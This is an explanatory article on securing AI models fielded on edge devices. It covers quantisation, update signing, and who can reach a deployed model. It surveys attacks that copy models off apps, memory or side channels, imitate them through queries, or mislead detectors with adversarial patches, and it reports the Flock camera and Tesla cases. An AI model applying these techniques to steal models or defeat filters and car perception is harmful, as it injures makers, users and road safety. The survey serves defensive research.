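# Security and update integrity for AI models deployed on millions of edge devices

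## How an AI model gets onto a device and who can reach it there

An on-device AI model runs on the phone, car or camera that collects its input, rather than on a server reached over the internet. The maker trains the model once, puts a copy on every device, and can then change those copies only by sending an update. Securing these models therefore means protecting software on devices that other people control, and ensuring that each update is genuine, reaches the device and works as intended. A maker's fleet is all the devices in use that run its software. A fielded model is a copy of a trained model that runs on a device outside the maker's control.

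The available counts of devices with AI models measure different things, and the largest are the least precise. Google reports that more than 250,000 applications, with billions of users, contain LiteRT (formerly TensorFlow Lite), its software for running models on devices. Apple (2026) put its installed base at more than 2.5 billion active devices in January. That figure includes every active Apple device, whatever it runs, but models are now an ordinary part of Apple's operating systems. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, counted 320 model files on one virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1, for tasks including reading text in pictures, sorting text messages and managing power. Even the much older iOS 12.5.8 contained five.

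Language models, which write and summarise text, need newer hardware and are on fewer devices. Gemini Nano, the language model that Google builds into Android, was available on over 140 million devices by April 2026, according to *Gemma 4* (McCullough, 2026). The only figure for Apple's equivalent is a proportion. Apple said that most users of iPhones able to run Apple Intelligence do use it, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reports Record-Setting 1Q 2026 Results* (2026). TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* puts the number of roadside cameras and number-plate readers from Flock, an American company, at about 120,000. That count doesn't show how much of the recognition happens inside each camera and how much on Flock's servers.

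### From training to a file

An object detector, a model that finds and names things in a picture, is a good example to follow because it can recognise a product in front of a phone, a pedestrian in front of a car or a lorry passing a roadside camera. Object detection was also the most common AI task in the 4,201 Android apps that Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) examined in *LLMAID*, making up about 25% of the AI functions they identified.

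The detector begins on its maker's servers as a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic, mostly multiplying its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and adding up the results. At first the weights are useless. Training repeatedly runs labelled pictures through the layers, measures how wrong the answer is, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. When training ends, the weights stop changing and the model only does inference, which means computing answers for new pictures.

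Google's developer pages list three steps for putting a model on a device: convert it, quantise it (store its weights in fewer bits) and deploy it. Conversion writes the layers and weights into one compact file and leaves out everything needed only for training. The same file can run on different kinds of hardware. Ultralytics, which makes the YOLO family of object detectors, advertises that a single exported model runs on mobile, embedded and edge devices and in web browsers.

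A model file lists operations and holds weights, but it cannot run by itself. A separate program, an inference engine such as LiteRT, reads the list and carries out each operation on the device's processor. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025), a study of the Android service that detects nudity in images, describes this arrangement. An app that contains a detector therefore usually contains an engine too, or uses one from the operating system.

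Ordinary software is compiled before it reaches a device. The compiler turns source code into instructions for one kind of processor and discards most of the names and structure that made the code readable. To reuse one function from a compiled program, someone must first work out where it starts, what it expects and what else it depends on. A model file, by contrast, keeps its structure because the engine needs it to run the model. The file also follows a known format. Writing fast engines for every chip is expensive, so most makers share a handful of them, most of which are open source. Anyone who knows the formats can recognise a model among thousands of other files and run it with the matching engine.

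Makers also want model files to be portable. *LiteRT* (Wang, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) presents the single-file format as a guarantee that existing models stay portable across Android, Apple's systems, Windows, Linux, the web and small connected devices. In Google's beginner's tutorial, the reader downloads one image classifier and runs that same file from a phone app, a web page and a desktop program. This portability also helps thieves, which is why copying models off devices has become a field of its own. Apple's compiled model bundles have no public documentation, and Agyemang and colleagues had to write their own conversion software before they could load 155 of them with standard desktop tools. The difficulty of reusing a copied model therefore varies by platform, though Apple's private format mainly delayed these researchers.

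### Storing the weights in fewer bits

Training normally keeps each weight as a 32-bit number, so a model with 3 billion weights would take up 12 gigabytes, more memory than most phones could spare. Quantisation shrinks the model, and *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025) describes the task as minimising the loss of accuracy while fitting the model into the available storage.

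The usual method replaces each weight with a small whole number. It needs two further numbers, which apply to a whole group of weights at once. The scale $s$ is the size of one step, and the zero point $z$ is the whole number that stands for a true zero. For a weight $w$, the stored value is

$$q = \text{round}(w/s + z)$$

and the engine recovers an approximate weight with

$$w \approx s(q - z).$$

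With a scale of $s = 0.02$ and a zero point of $z = 0$, a weight of 0.513 becomes 0.513 / 0.02 = 25.65, which rounds to 26, so the file stores 26. Reading it back gives 26 × 0.02 = 0.52, an error of 0.007. At this scale, rounding changes any weight inside the range by at most 0.01, half a step.

The format also limits how large a weight can be. Eight bits can represent 256 whole numbers, and Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* restricts weights to the range from −127 to 127, with a zero point of 0. At a scale of 0.02, the largest weight the file can hold is 2.54. A weight of 3 would come out as 150, which the converter would reduce to 127, so the engine would read 2.54. A larger scale widens the range but makes the steps between values coarser. The format eases this tradeoff by allowing a separate scale for each slice of a layer's weights.

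The zero point is useful for the intermediate results passed between layers, which often have no negative values. If they run from 0 to 5.1, for example, setting $s = 0.02$ and $z = -128$ gives stored values from −128 to 127, which uses all 256 codes. Google keeps the zero point at 0 for weights because any other value would add a calculation to every inference.

Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts storage to a quarter, and current language models use even fewer bits. Li, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describe an on-device model of about 3 billion weights at 2 bits each. Two bits allow only four different values, but they reduce the model from 12 gigabytes to roughly 0.75. Rounding the weights this coarsely after ordinary training would ruin the model, so Apple used quantisation-aware training, which imitates the rounding during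 training so that the weights reach values that still work once rounded. Google's Gemma 4 E2B, an openly available language model, is a 2.58-gigabyte file. According to Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* (2026), it runs in under 1.5 gigabytes of memory on some devices, partly because it uses 2-bit and 4-bit weights. It produces about 47 tokens (word fragments) a second on the main processor of a Samsung S26 Ultra and 8 on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer.

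Quantisation does not keep a model's weights secret. The engine needs the scale and the zero point to use the small whole numbers, so the file contains both, and anyone who has the file can apply the second formula to recover weights close, but not equal, to the originals. The model on the device therefore also differs slightly from the trained one. According to Google's specification, chips may deviate slightly in how they carry out the arithmetic, so two devices with the same file may not give bit-identical answers.

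### Delivery, hashes and signatures

The way a model is delivered to a device determines who can replace it later. Agyemang and colleagues found three delivery routes on Apple's systems. Some models are part of the operating system and change only when the system is updated. Others arrive as separate packages that let Apple test variants without a system update. The rest are downloaded on demand and kept outside the system's protected storage.

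An Android app can carry its own detector, have Google Play deliver the model and the engine to phones that can run them, or call the language model built into the phone. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of fitting a small language model into a mobile app, compared using the app's own model with using the built-in one. The developer could replace the app's own model by changing a setting, but could not replace the built-in model because Google chooses it. If the built-in model has a problem, the developer can drop the feature or wait for a fix. In a car or a roadside camera, the device maker usually controls all the software, and the detector tends to come bundled with it.

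However a model file arrives, the device must check that it is the file the maker sent. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a SHA-256 hash. Comparing hashes is therefore a quick and reliable way to check whether two files are identical. Agyemang and colleagues used hashes to show that all 22 uncompiled model files they took from an iPad system were identical to the iPhone versions, so a flaw in an iPad file is also in its iPhone counterpart.

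A hash does not identify who made a file, so an attacker who can replace both the file and its published hash will pass the check. Digital signatures address this problem. The maker keeps a secret number, the private key, and uses it to compute a signature from the file's hash. Every device holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot produce them. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved exactly these bytes, but not that the bytes are safe or the newest version. This is one reason update systems sign a manifest, a list of files with their hashes and version numbers.

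When a device checks its models also matters. Apple's devices start from a signed, read-only system volume and verify it at start-up. According to Agyemang and colleagues, the system does not check individual files again when it uses them, so it would not recheck a model that someone managed to alter after start-up. Models that the phone downloads later sit outside that volume, so its seal does not protect them and they depend on whatever check the download service makes.

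### Four kinds of attacker

What an attacker can do to a deployed model depends mostly on how much access they have to it. An attacker with the least access needs no password and can only give the device inputs, such as a sticker on a road sign, a patterned shirt, a sound or a text message. The goal might be to make a car misread a sign, a camera miss a face or number plate, or a spam filter let a fraudulent message through. Agyemang and colleagues rank attackers by capability and put the remote sender of content at the bottom, but they consider that attacker the most important one for features that users see, such as spam filtering.

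A remote intruder runs code on a device, or intercepts the connection between the device and its maker, without being near the device. *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)*, a paper first published in 2019 that sets out what Android defends against, assumes that an adversary may have full control of the network and that phones will run untrusted code. That code may arrive in an app that looks harmless. On an iPhone, such an app can feed inputs to some of the system's models but cannot rewrite them. An intruder with full administrator rights can read every model file, but also needs control of the start-up process to alter those in the protected system volume. Intruders usually want private data. They target a model when it protects something, as a face-unlock model or content filter does, or when they hope to change its behaviour on many devices at once.

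A thief has the device in hand and as much time as they like. Phones are easy to lose, so the Android paper includes among its threats an adversary with complete physical control of a locked phone. A phone thief wants the data or the resale value. A roadside camera is left unattended on a pole, and someone who steals one may want the model inside it or the keys the camera uses to prove its identity to its maker's servers.

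A device's owner can also reach the model, because they know the passwords and can open the device without breaking in. Owners may want to use a feature they have not paid for or remove a restriction. A rival company can buy one unit and study the model for as long as it likes. In October 2026, South Korean police acted against drivers who had allegedly unlocked Full Self-Driving, Tesla's supervised driving system, on cars not approved for it. Most Tesla owners there have a motive to do this, since they cannot legally use the system. Kalmowitz (2026), in *Tesla Allegedly Misled Thousands Of South Korean Customers About 'Full Self-Driving'*, reported that only 20% of the Teslas registered in the country may legally use it, because those cars were built in the United States and the others in China.

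The suspects had imported hardware from Europe and China and exchanged advice on hiding the activation records, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers*. Reports differ on whether police arrested them. Kenney (2026), in *80 Tesla Owners Arrested For Allegedly 'Jailbreaking' Full Self-Driving Mode*, reported arrests. Schock (2026), in *Schwarzfahrer 🚗 Tesla-Fahrer knacken Full-Self-Driving-Sperre*, an AI-assisted German article that draws on Korean and other press reports, wrote that police sent 80 owners to prosecutors without arresting them and knew of no accidents. The owners face up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won, about $15,000. The reports describe owners bypassing a regional lock, and none describes a change to the driving model itself. Both the lock and the activation records were in the car, where the owners had access to them.

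An attacker can combine these roles because the copies of a model in a fleet are often identical. Someone can buy one camera, examine its model as the owner, and then use what they learned to attack other cameras of that type from the street with only a printed pattern.

### When the maker keeps the only copy

When a model runs in a data centre, users send a picture or a question and receive an answer, and the weights stay on the maker's machines. Anyone can still submit a misleading input, and a patient user can still try to build an imitation of the model from its answers. But the thief and the owner have no copy of the model on a device to extract, and the intruder has to break into the maker's own network. The maker can log requests, block an abusive account, and replace the model for every user at once. A mistake also reaches every user at once, though the maker can undo it just as fast.

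Makers give up that control for reasons that have little to do with security. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 studies, lists the benefits as faster answers, less network traffic and data that never leaves the device, and the drawbacks as more maintenance and tighter limits on the model. Many products now use both device and server models. In June 2026 Apple announced five models for one generation of Apple Intelligence, two for devices and three for servers. The phone keeps all 20 billion weights of the larger device model in flash storage and loads 1 to 4 billion into memory at a time. Apple can correct a server model in one place, but it has to send a correction to either device model to every phone that holds a copy.

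Those phones do not all have the same version of the model. Google's newest AI features require at least 12 gigabytes of memory and an approved chip. At the end of August 2026, Google's list for the latest Gemini Nano had seven phones, according to Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026). Earlier versions were already on more than 140 million devices. Each version has its own weights, so Google cannot fix the older ones by sending out the latest.

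## Copying a model off a device

Every phone or camera that receives a model gives someone a chance to copy it. Model extraction means obtaining an exact or approximate copy of a model that one was only meant to use. An attacker who gets the weights has white-box access and can compute the model's response to any input on their own computer. An attacker who can only send inputs and see the outputs has black-box access. Most published methods are designed to obtain the weights, though some only produce a model that behaves in much the same way.

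### Reading the file

The simplest way to copy a model is to download the Android app that contains it and unpack the app, which anyone can do without access to a victim's phone. If the developer left the model file as the converter produced it, the attacker gets the exact weights that run on every customer's device. The copy runs as well as the original, but its rounded weights make it a worse starting point for further training.

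*SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey that also re-ran earlier attacks and defences, traces measurements of model protection back to 2019, when Xu and colleagues searched 16,500 Google Play apps and found 211 models. Developers had encrypted 19.2% of these and obfuscated 39.2%, scrambling the names or structure to make the model hard to interpret. In 2021, Sun and colleagues examined a larger collection from three app stores and found that between 34% and 76% of the models had no protection, depending on the store. One model appeared in more than 80 apps, which users had downloaded millions of times.

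Nayan and colleagues then repeated the exercise on about 210,000 Android apps from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 model files, so fewer than 8% of the apps contained one. They removed duplicates by comparing hashes, which left about 3,000 distinct models. They could read 33.83% of the distinct models and 48.81% of all files without breaking any protection, and the share rose over the four years they covered.

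The two percentages differ because unprotected models are reused more. By a rough calculation from these figures, each readable model appears in about eight places and each protected one in about four. The gap may be partly due to the counting method. If two apps encrypt the same model with different keys, the files have different hashes, so a count by hash treats them as two models. The true share of distinct models that anyone can read may therefore be higher than a third.

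Some of this neglect arises because most available protections work only with one vendor's products. The few that researchers have published focus on TensorFlow, Google's older machine-learning software, but only about 7% of the models in the collection were pure TensorFlow models.

### Running the feature without reading the model

A model file is of limited use to someone who doesn't know how to prepare its input or interpret its output. An image classifier might expect a picture of a certain size with its colours scaled in a certain way, and return a list of 200 numbers with no labels. The instructions for both steps are in the app's code. Nayan and colleagues count this as a real obstacle to using models taken from apps.

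*DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids the obstacle by leaving the model in the app. Its software finds the parts of an app that run the model and makes the app run them on inputs the researchers choose. The researchers tested it on 1,511 Google Play apps with on-device models, chosen for their install numbers as of September 2021, and got meaningful results from 1,250 of them (82.73%). An attacker needs only the public app and their own phone to get the original model's exact outputs, but may never see its weights.

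This result is better evidence that current protections are weak than the file counts are. Among the apps, 821 stored their models in custom formats that outsiders cannot easily read, but Ren and colleagues could still use 88.43% of those. Licence checks also did little to stop them, because apps usually run the checks in the same code that the researchers were borrowing. Ren and colleagues warn that a thief could put such an app on a server and offer its features to others for free, and could also query the model without limit to look for inputs that fool it.

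The 82.73% figure applies to popular Android apps that ordinary analysis tools can unpack, not to iPhone apps or heavily hardened apps. Even so, a developer who encrypts the model but leaves the rest of the app unprotected has protected the weights more than the feature that uses them.

### Taking the model from memory or from compiled code

Encryption protects a model file until the app needs it. The inference engine cannot compute on encrypted weights in a reasonable time, so the app decrypts them first and keeps a readable copy in the device's memory while the model runs. Someone who controls the device and can get the app to start the model may be able to copy the decrypted weights from memory. Sun and colleagues recovered a model this way even though its developers had used three layers of encryption.

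The method does not scale well. Nayan and colleagues found only 27 distinct encrypted models in their collection in formats that the published software could handle. They tried it on ten of these, picked at random, and recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps resisted inspection or never started the model. Others required a phone number from a particular country, or a local bank account, to turn on the feature that used the model. The software also had trouble locating the start and end of a model in memory.

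Ten models is a small sample, and most of these failures would not stop a determined thief. A company that wants a particular rival's model can open a bank account to get access to it. The experiment is better evidence that encryption prevents mass copying than that it protects any one model.

Some developers turn the model into ordinary program code before shipping it, so there is no separate model file to copy. An attacker then needs the app or the device's firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs it) and the skill to reconstruct the layers from the instructions. The program must still contain the weights because it multiplies by them, so a successful reconstruction can give the same answers as the original, though the compiler may have merged or reordered layers. Nayan and colleagues class this conversion as a defence, and it does stop attackers who only search for model files.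 The difficulty of reconstruction depends partly on whether someone has already worked out how to do it, as Agyemang and colleagues did for Apple's compiled format.

### Timing, power and radio emissions

A processor's running time, power use and faint radio signals all depend on what it is computing. Researchers call these side channels. For example, a layer with twice as many weights takes roughly twice as long, so timing alone can reveal a layer's size. Power use can reveal more, because multiplying by one number draws very slightly more current than multiplying by another, and averaging many measurements makes the difference visible.

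The quality of the copy varies widely. Attacks that watch how a program uses the processor's cache, its small fast memory, typically recover the network's structure but none of its weights. Other researchers have recovered both for some networks from timing and electromagnetic signals. The most complete result in the survey by Nayan and colleagues was a model with the same structure and weights as the original, recovered by recording the traffic between a computer's main processor and its graphics card.

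These attacks require either measuring equipment on or beside the device, or code running on the same chip and sharing memory with the model. Nayan and colleagues re-ran two of them, and neither worked on models from real apps. The first reproduced its published results but failed on these models because of incompatible log files. The second supported only four types of hardware, all outdated. These failures show that the research software is fragile, but they are weak evidence of whether a well-funded laboratory could make the same techniques work on a current phone.

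For now, side channels mainly concern makers who have blocked the easier ways to copy a model, for example by running the whole model inside protected hardware. An attacker who can read the model file has no reason to measure the device's radio emissions. Nayan and colleagues found more published attacks than defences in this area and knew of no defence from industry.

### Imitating the model through queries

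An attacker can also copy a model with only black-box access, without touching its file or hardware. They send it many inputs, record the answers, and train their own model to reproduce them. In the simplest versions of this attack, the target returns only a label such as "cat".

The copy is always approximate, and there are two ways of measuring how good it is. Accuracy is how often the copy is right. Fidelity, in the definition of Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, is how closely the copy matches the target. For a classifier, the usual measure is

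$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{inputs on which the two models agree}}{\text{inputs tested}}.$$

A copy can be as accurate as the original and still disagree with it on many inputs. Suppose each classifies 900 out of 1,000 pictures correctly. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on all 1,000 pictures and fidelity is 100%. If their mistakes fall on entirely different pictures, they agree on only 800 and fidelity is 80%. A rival who wants a working product cares about accuracy, but someone looking for the original's mistakes needs fidelity, because a copy that makes different mistakes will mislead them.

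Zhao and colleagues report that researchers have imitated language models at low cost and reconstructed object detectors and path planners for self-driving cars with black-box access. Most of this research targets models on servers. Nayan and colleagues tried to test a published toolkit on models from real apps but found only eight in the format it required, and none would load. In the toolkit's original setting, they got 92% to 94% accuracy.

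They also doubt that the attack is practical on a device, since thousands of queries would use noticeable power and a defender might detect and stop the process. That argument applies to an attacker using someone else's phone, but a person who bought the phone to steal its model can plug it in and run queries all week unobserved. The attack also used only about 34 joules on a simple network in their measurements, while a typical phone battery holds around 55,000. Larger models would take more energy, but a device's owner can query its model without limit, which no server allows.

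### Two devices that people opened

The measurements above come from research on apps, and field cases are much rarer. In September 2026 a hacker group calling itself stegan0gram took down a roadside camera belonging to Flock, the American company whose number-plate readers appeared earlier. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reports that the group copied nearly all the data inside the camera and gave the files to journalists. The group also said it would publish its method so that others could do the same.

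The Flock camera ran Android, and parts of its storage were unencrypted. One of those parts held an encryption key that unlocked another area containing much of the camera's video and still images (Constantin, 2026, *"Why just destroy them": Hackers crack open a Flock camera*). Much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted. *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the 27,321 clips were silent and lasted a second or two each, and that logs covering about 21 days showed the camera had taken roughly 1.6 million images of 50,200 vehicles. *Former Secret Service cybercrime expert weighs in on privacy* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the camera yielded 1.6 million images, but TechSpot's account suggests that this number comes from the logs.

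Flock replied that removing and tampering with its cameras is illegal, that nobody had reported the matter through its disclosure process, and that it lacked the detail to assess the claims. The company had faced a similar problem in 2025, when the security researcher Jon Gaines documented flaws in one of its readers. It said then that an attacker would need physical access and that images stayed on a camera only briefly after upload. The hackers did need physical access, but the thousands of clips they found seem inconsistent with the claim that images stayed only briefly. Sinkewicz cites an outside expert who says nobody breached Flock's cloud network.

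The reports give much less information about the models. The camera ran about 20 apps built by Flock, and its software selected and cropped useful frames before uploading them, so it must have done some detection itself. It also detected people, and sometimes mistook bumper stickers for number plates. Flock's servers appeared to read the plates and identify vehicles, in which case the plate-reading model could not have been copied from the camera. TechSpot reports that tests found people in 11 of the recovered clips, but not whether the testers used Flock's own detector, so it is unclear whether the hackers have a working copy of any Flock model. TechSpot also does not say whether the key was unique to that camera. If other cameras shared it, one stolen camera would help attackers open the others.

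The other case involved Tesla's driving computer. In December 2023 Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob, security researchers from the Technical University of Berlin, told the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany, how they had gained full administrator rights on it. The attack required physical access to the circuit board and let them extract code, user data and the unique key that the computer used to identify itself to Tesla's servers. Their summary of the talk lists the driving models among the things that Tesla's hardware security keeps from competitors, but not among the things they extracted. Full administrator rights would normally be enough to read a model as it runs, so the case shows that the protection around the models failed, but not that anyone obtained a usable copy.

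### Encryption, and where the key is

Encrypting the model file is the defence that uses the fewest computing resources. Samsung's Knox and Apple's Core ML both offer it. In tests by Nayan and colleagues, a Pixel 6 phone decrypted a one-megabyte file in 0.02 seconds. Encryption used about 3 joules, while the other attacks and defences they measured used around 30. The developer has to manage the keys, and large models take longer to load.

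The device has to decrypt the model by itself, often with no network connection, so everything it needs to do that, including the key, must be on the device. Sun and colleagues found apps that shipped the key in the same package as the encrypted model, and the Flock camera kept a key to its footage in unencrypted storage. Anyone who can copy the storage gets both the encrypted file and the key, so the encryption only delays them until they find the key.

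An encryption key protects a model better when it is stored where a thief cannot copy it. Many devices have a separate security chip, or a protected area of the main processor, that stores keys and never releases them to ordinary software. The maker can also keep the key on a server and send it only to a device that proves it is running approved software. Either approach stops someone who has copied only the device's storage from decrypting the model, but the readable model is still in memory after the app decrypts it.

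One program can collect unencrypted models from 200,000 apps unattended. Encryption still helps in practice because it forces an attacker to work on each app separately, and the failed attempt on ten encrypted models shows how tedious this is.

### Obfuscation

Obfuscation leaves a model readable but hard to understand. A developer can remove the names from a model file, store the model in a private format or turn it into program code. MMGuard, a system described by Nayan and colleagues, adds an extra input for a secret token, and the model gives wrong answers without the token. These methods add little computation, but most are tied to one inference engine, so a developer who changes engines has to start again.

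These defenses have a poor record against a serious attacker. The 821 apps with custom formats in effect tested obfuscation, and Ren and colleagues could reuse the models from nearly nine in ten. An app that has to supply its own secret token has the same problem as one that carries its own key.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor kept separate from the main operating system, so that even someone with full administrator rights cannot read its memory. Running a model entirely inside one would prevent attackers from copying it from memory. But these environments usually have far less memory than even Apple's heavily quantised phone model needs, which is roughly 0.75 gigabytes, and most cannot use the graphics or AI chips that make models fast.

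Researchers have therefore tried to split the work. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of linear layers, which multiply an input $x$ by weights $W$. A design called Slalom keeps the rest of the network inside the protected area and sends the linear work to a fast chip outside, after adding a random number $r$ to hide the input. The fast chip returns $W(x + r)$, and the protected side subtracts $Wr$, which it calculated beforehand:

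$$W(x + r) - Wr = Wx.$$

With $W = 3$, $x = 5$ and $r = 40$, the outside chip receives only $x + r = 45$ and returns 135, and the protected side subtracts $Wr = 120$ to get 15. This hides the user's photograph but not the model, because the outside chip needs $W$ to do the multiplication.

The protected side can also disguise the weights. In the simplest version, it multiplies them by a secret number $a$, lets the fast chip calculate $(aW)x$, and divides the result by $a$. This is too weak because the ratios between the weights stay visible. ShadowNet, a published system of this type, uses a more elaborate transformation and random noise.

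Nayan and colleagues reproduced ShadowNet's results on the three small image models from its original paper, in an emulated environment. Each model took a lot of manual work to set up, including dividing up the layers and writing separate programs for the protected and unprotected sides. They could not try ShadowNet on the models they had collected from apps. The evidence for splitting therefore comes from laboratory tests on networks far smaller than the language models now on phones.

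Hardware protection also has a limit that better hardware won't remove, because the protected model must return outputs to the app. Someone who controls the app can keep querying the model, and can use the feature or train an imitation without access to the weights.

### Misleading the copyist

Some defences change the model's answers instead. One alters the output scores slightly, so that an imitation trained on them learns the wrong thing. Its designers reported that this reduced the imitation's accuracy by up to 65% and the original's by 1% to 2%. Another deliberately gives wrong answers to images unlike those the model was built for, on the assumption that attackers send such images. In published tests, it cut the imitation's accuracy to 14.3%. Nayan and colleagues found that both defences reduced the original model's accuracy by less than 1% on standard research datasets.

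An average loss of 1% may hide a serious problem, because real but unusual inputs, such as a pedestrian in a costume, also look unlike the training data. A car that gave a deliberately wrong answer to such an input would be dangerous. Attackers can also avoid the defence by sending ordinary photographs, as some newer methods do. A third group of defences watches for suspicious patterns of queries. This is sensible on a server, but on a phone the attacker owns the device that runs the monitor.

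### Watermarks

A watermark helps a model's maker prove copying afterwards, but doesn't prevent it. Zhao and colleagues list watermarking among the main defences. In a common form, the maker picks some odd inputs, assigns each a secret answer, and trains the model to give those answers. If a rival's product gives the same answers to those inputs, it probably contains a copy.

An unrelated model is very unlikely to match many of the maker's secret labels by chance. If the maker labels 20 secret pictures at random from ten possible labels, an unrelated model would match two on average, and the chance of it matching ten or more is about seven in a million.

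The extra training that embeds a watermark takes up some of the model's capacity, and the watermark must survive both quantisation and any retraining by the thief. To detect a copy, someone must suspect a product and be able to query it, which is hard if the copy runs inside another company's private system. All the devices in a fleet usually receive the same file, so the watermark identifies the maker but not the device that leaked the model. Marking each device's copy separately would solve that, but every device would then need its own file and hash, which would complicate updates.

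### What researchers have studied

The 2026 review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues lists 61 papers in its selection table, 17 on attacks and 44 on defences. Its introduction refers to 71 works, but the table's count is the better one to use because the table identifies the papers. Model theft is the subject of about a quarter of the attack papers (about four) and half of the defence papers (more than 20).

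The problem of model copying is far from solved. Many of the defences are prototypes, and outsiders cannot check all of them. Of the 50 attacks and defences that Nayan and colleagues list, 22 have no public code. They reproduced 24 of the other 28, but several of those then failed on models from real apps. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite an earlier survey of microcontrollers, the tiny processors in sensors and appliances, which found that obfuscation and other strong countermeasures need more computing power than those chips have.

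### Does it matter if comparable models are free?

Most of this effort may be wasted, because anyone can download Gemma 4 E2B and a thief gains little by extracting a similar language model from an app. The app-store figures support this view. Nayan and colleagues' 16,500 files contained about 3,000 distinct models, and Sun and colleagues found one model in more than 80 apps, so it was plainly not any one developer's secret. None of the app-store studies estimated the value of the models they copied, so a high extraction rate is not evidence of large losses.

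The objection is strong for general-purpose models but weak for specialised ones. A model trained on a hospital's heart recordings or a bank's fraud records may have no public equivalent, because the data is private. The weights can also leak information about that data. Nayan and colleagues note that a copied model makes it easier to find out whether a particular person's records were used in training.

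Copying also matters for reasons other than the model's price. Someone trying to get an image past a filter, such as the nudity detector that Guyomard and colleagues studied, wants a copy of that exact filter so that they can test images against it in private. A free model of similar quality is a poorer substitute because it makes different mistakes. A public model is a better substitute when the maker built its product on it. Ren and colleagues report that researchers have already used public models as stand-ins for the ones inside apps. An attacker who recognises the base model has most of the weights before touching the device, so encrypting the file protects only the changes the maker made in its own training.

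## Inputs made to mislead models in the field

An attacker who has copied a model off a device can search the copy for adversarial inputs, which are images, objects or sounds made to mislead a model, and then use them against the original. Some attackers don't need the copy, because an input made to mislead one model sometimes misleads another, an effect researchers call transfer. A pattern designed on a free public detector may therefore work on the private detector inside a car. Published success rates for transfer range from almost 0% to almost 100%, depending heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do and how the rest of the product uses the model's answers.

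### Why a small change is enough

Training uses the gradient of the error to calculate how to change each weight so that the error shrinks. An attacker with white-box access can keep the weights fixed and use the same method to calculate how to change each pixel so that the error grows.

A one-layer model is enough to see why tiny shifts add up. It multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results:

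$$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Suppose an image model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, and a positive score means "stop sign". A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 inputs. Each colour value runs from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Few people would notice if every colour value changed by 0.01. If the changes go up or down at random, their effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.04. If each value instead moves in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. In the usual conversion, a score of 5 means more than 99% confidence, so a fall from 5 to about −10 would take the model from near certainty that it sees a stop sign to near certainty that it doesn't.

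Real networks have many layers and don't respond this evenly, but their response to small changes is close enough to even for the method to work. Noise from a cheap camera rarely does the same damage because its direction is random.

Models also rely on different features from people. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated pictures based on stop signs, leaving out one feature at a time (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*). When the word STOP was missing, 100 human participants recognised only 19% of the pictures as stop signs, while the detector still accepted 82%. When the usual shape was missing, the detector accepted 62%. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the researchers designed the pictures to mislead the detector, and they made only three of each type. The results still show that a model can accept a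 picture that lacks features people rely on.

### From pixels to objects

An attacker who sends a picture to a phone controls every pixel, whereas the pixels produced by a sticker on a road sign also depend on the camera, the weather and the road. A car doing 30 miles per hour covers the last 30 metres before a sign in about 2.2 seconds, so a camera that takes 20 frames a second captures the sign about 45 times, larger each time and from a changing angle. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and fine detail disappears at a distance.

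To mislead a model in the field, a pattern has to work at different distances, angles and light levels, so researchers design it to work on average over many simulated views. This makes the pattern easier to see. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *The Outline of Deception* that physical patterns usually have to be much larger than digital ones, and that on road signs they work best on the numbers and symbols that drivers look at. The researchers put their own patches along the edge of the sign instead, and misled academic sign classifiers in up to 90% of tests. They did not test a car maker's system.

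*PHANTOM* (2025), a paper on objects that mislead a car's camera only from certain viewpoints, traces the field to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues discovered that small, deliberate changes to inputs could mislead neural networks. Ji and colleagues credit a team led by Kevin Eykholt with the first study of how well traffic sign classifiers withstood such changes. The team put printed black and white stickers on real signs, and the classifiers misread the signs. Newspapers and technology magazines covered the work widely in 2017, often as a warning about self-driving cars, although the classifiers were research models and no production car had misread the signs.

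### Four cars on a rooftop

For years almost nobody tested whether the stickers worked on production cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found six studies that had hidden or faked signs in the physical world. Two of them had tested their attacks on a production car, one model each, and one did not name the car.

Wang and colleagues tested four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. They tried stickers from three published methods on each pair and designed each sticker once on each of two public detectors, for a total of 30 combinations. They had no access to any car maker's model, so every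 test depended on transfer from the public detectors to the cars.

The tests took place on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles per hour, with three runs for each combination. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign at the point where the driver needed it. Every car displayed every unaltered sign. The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

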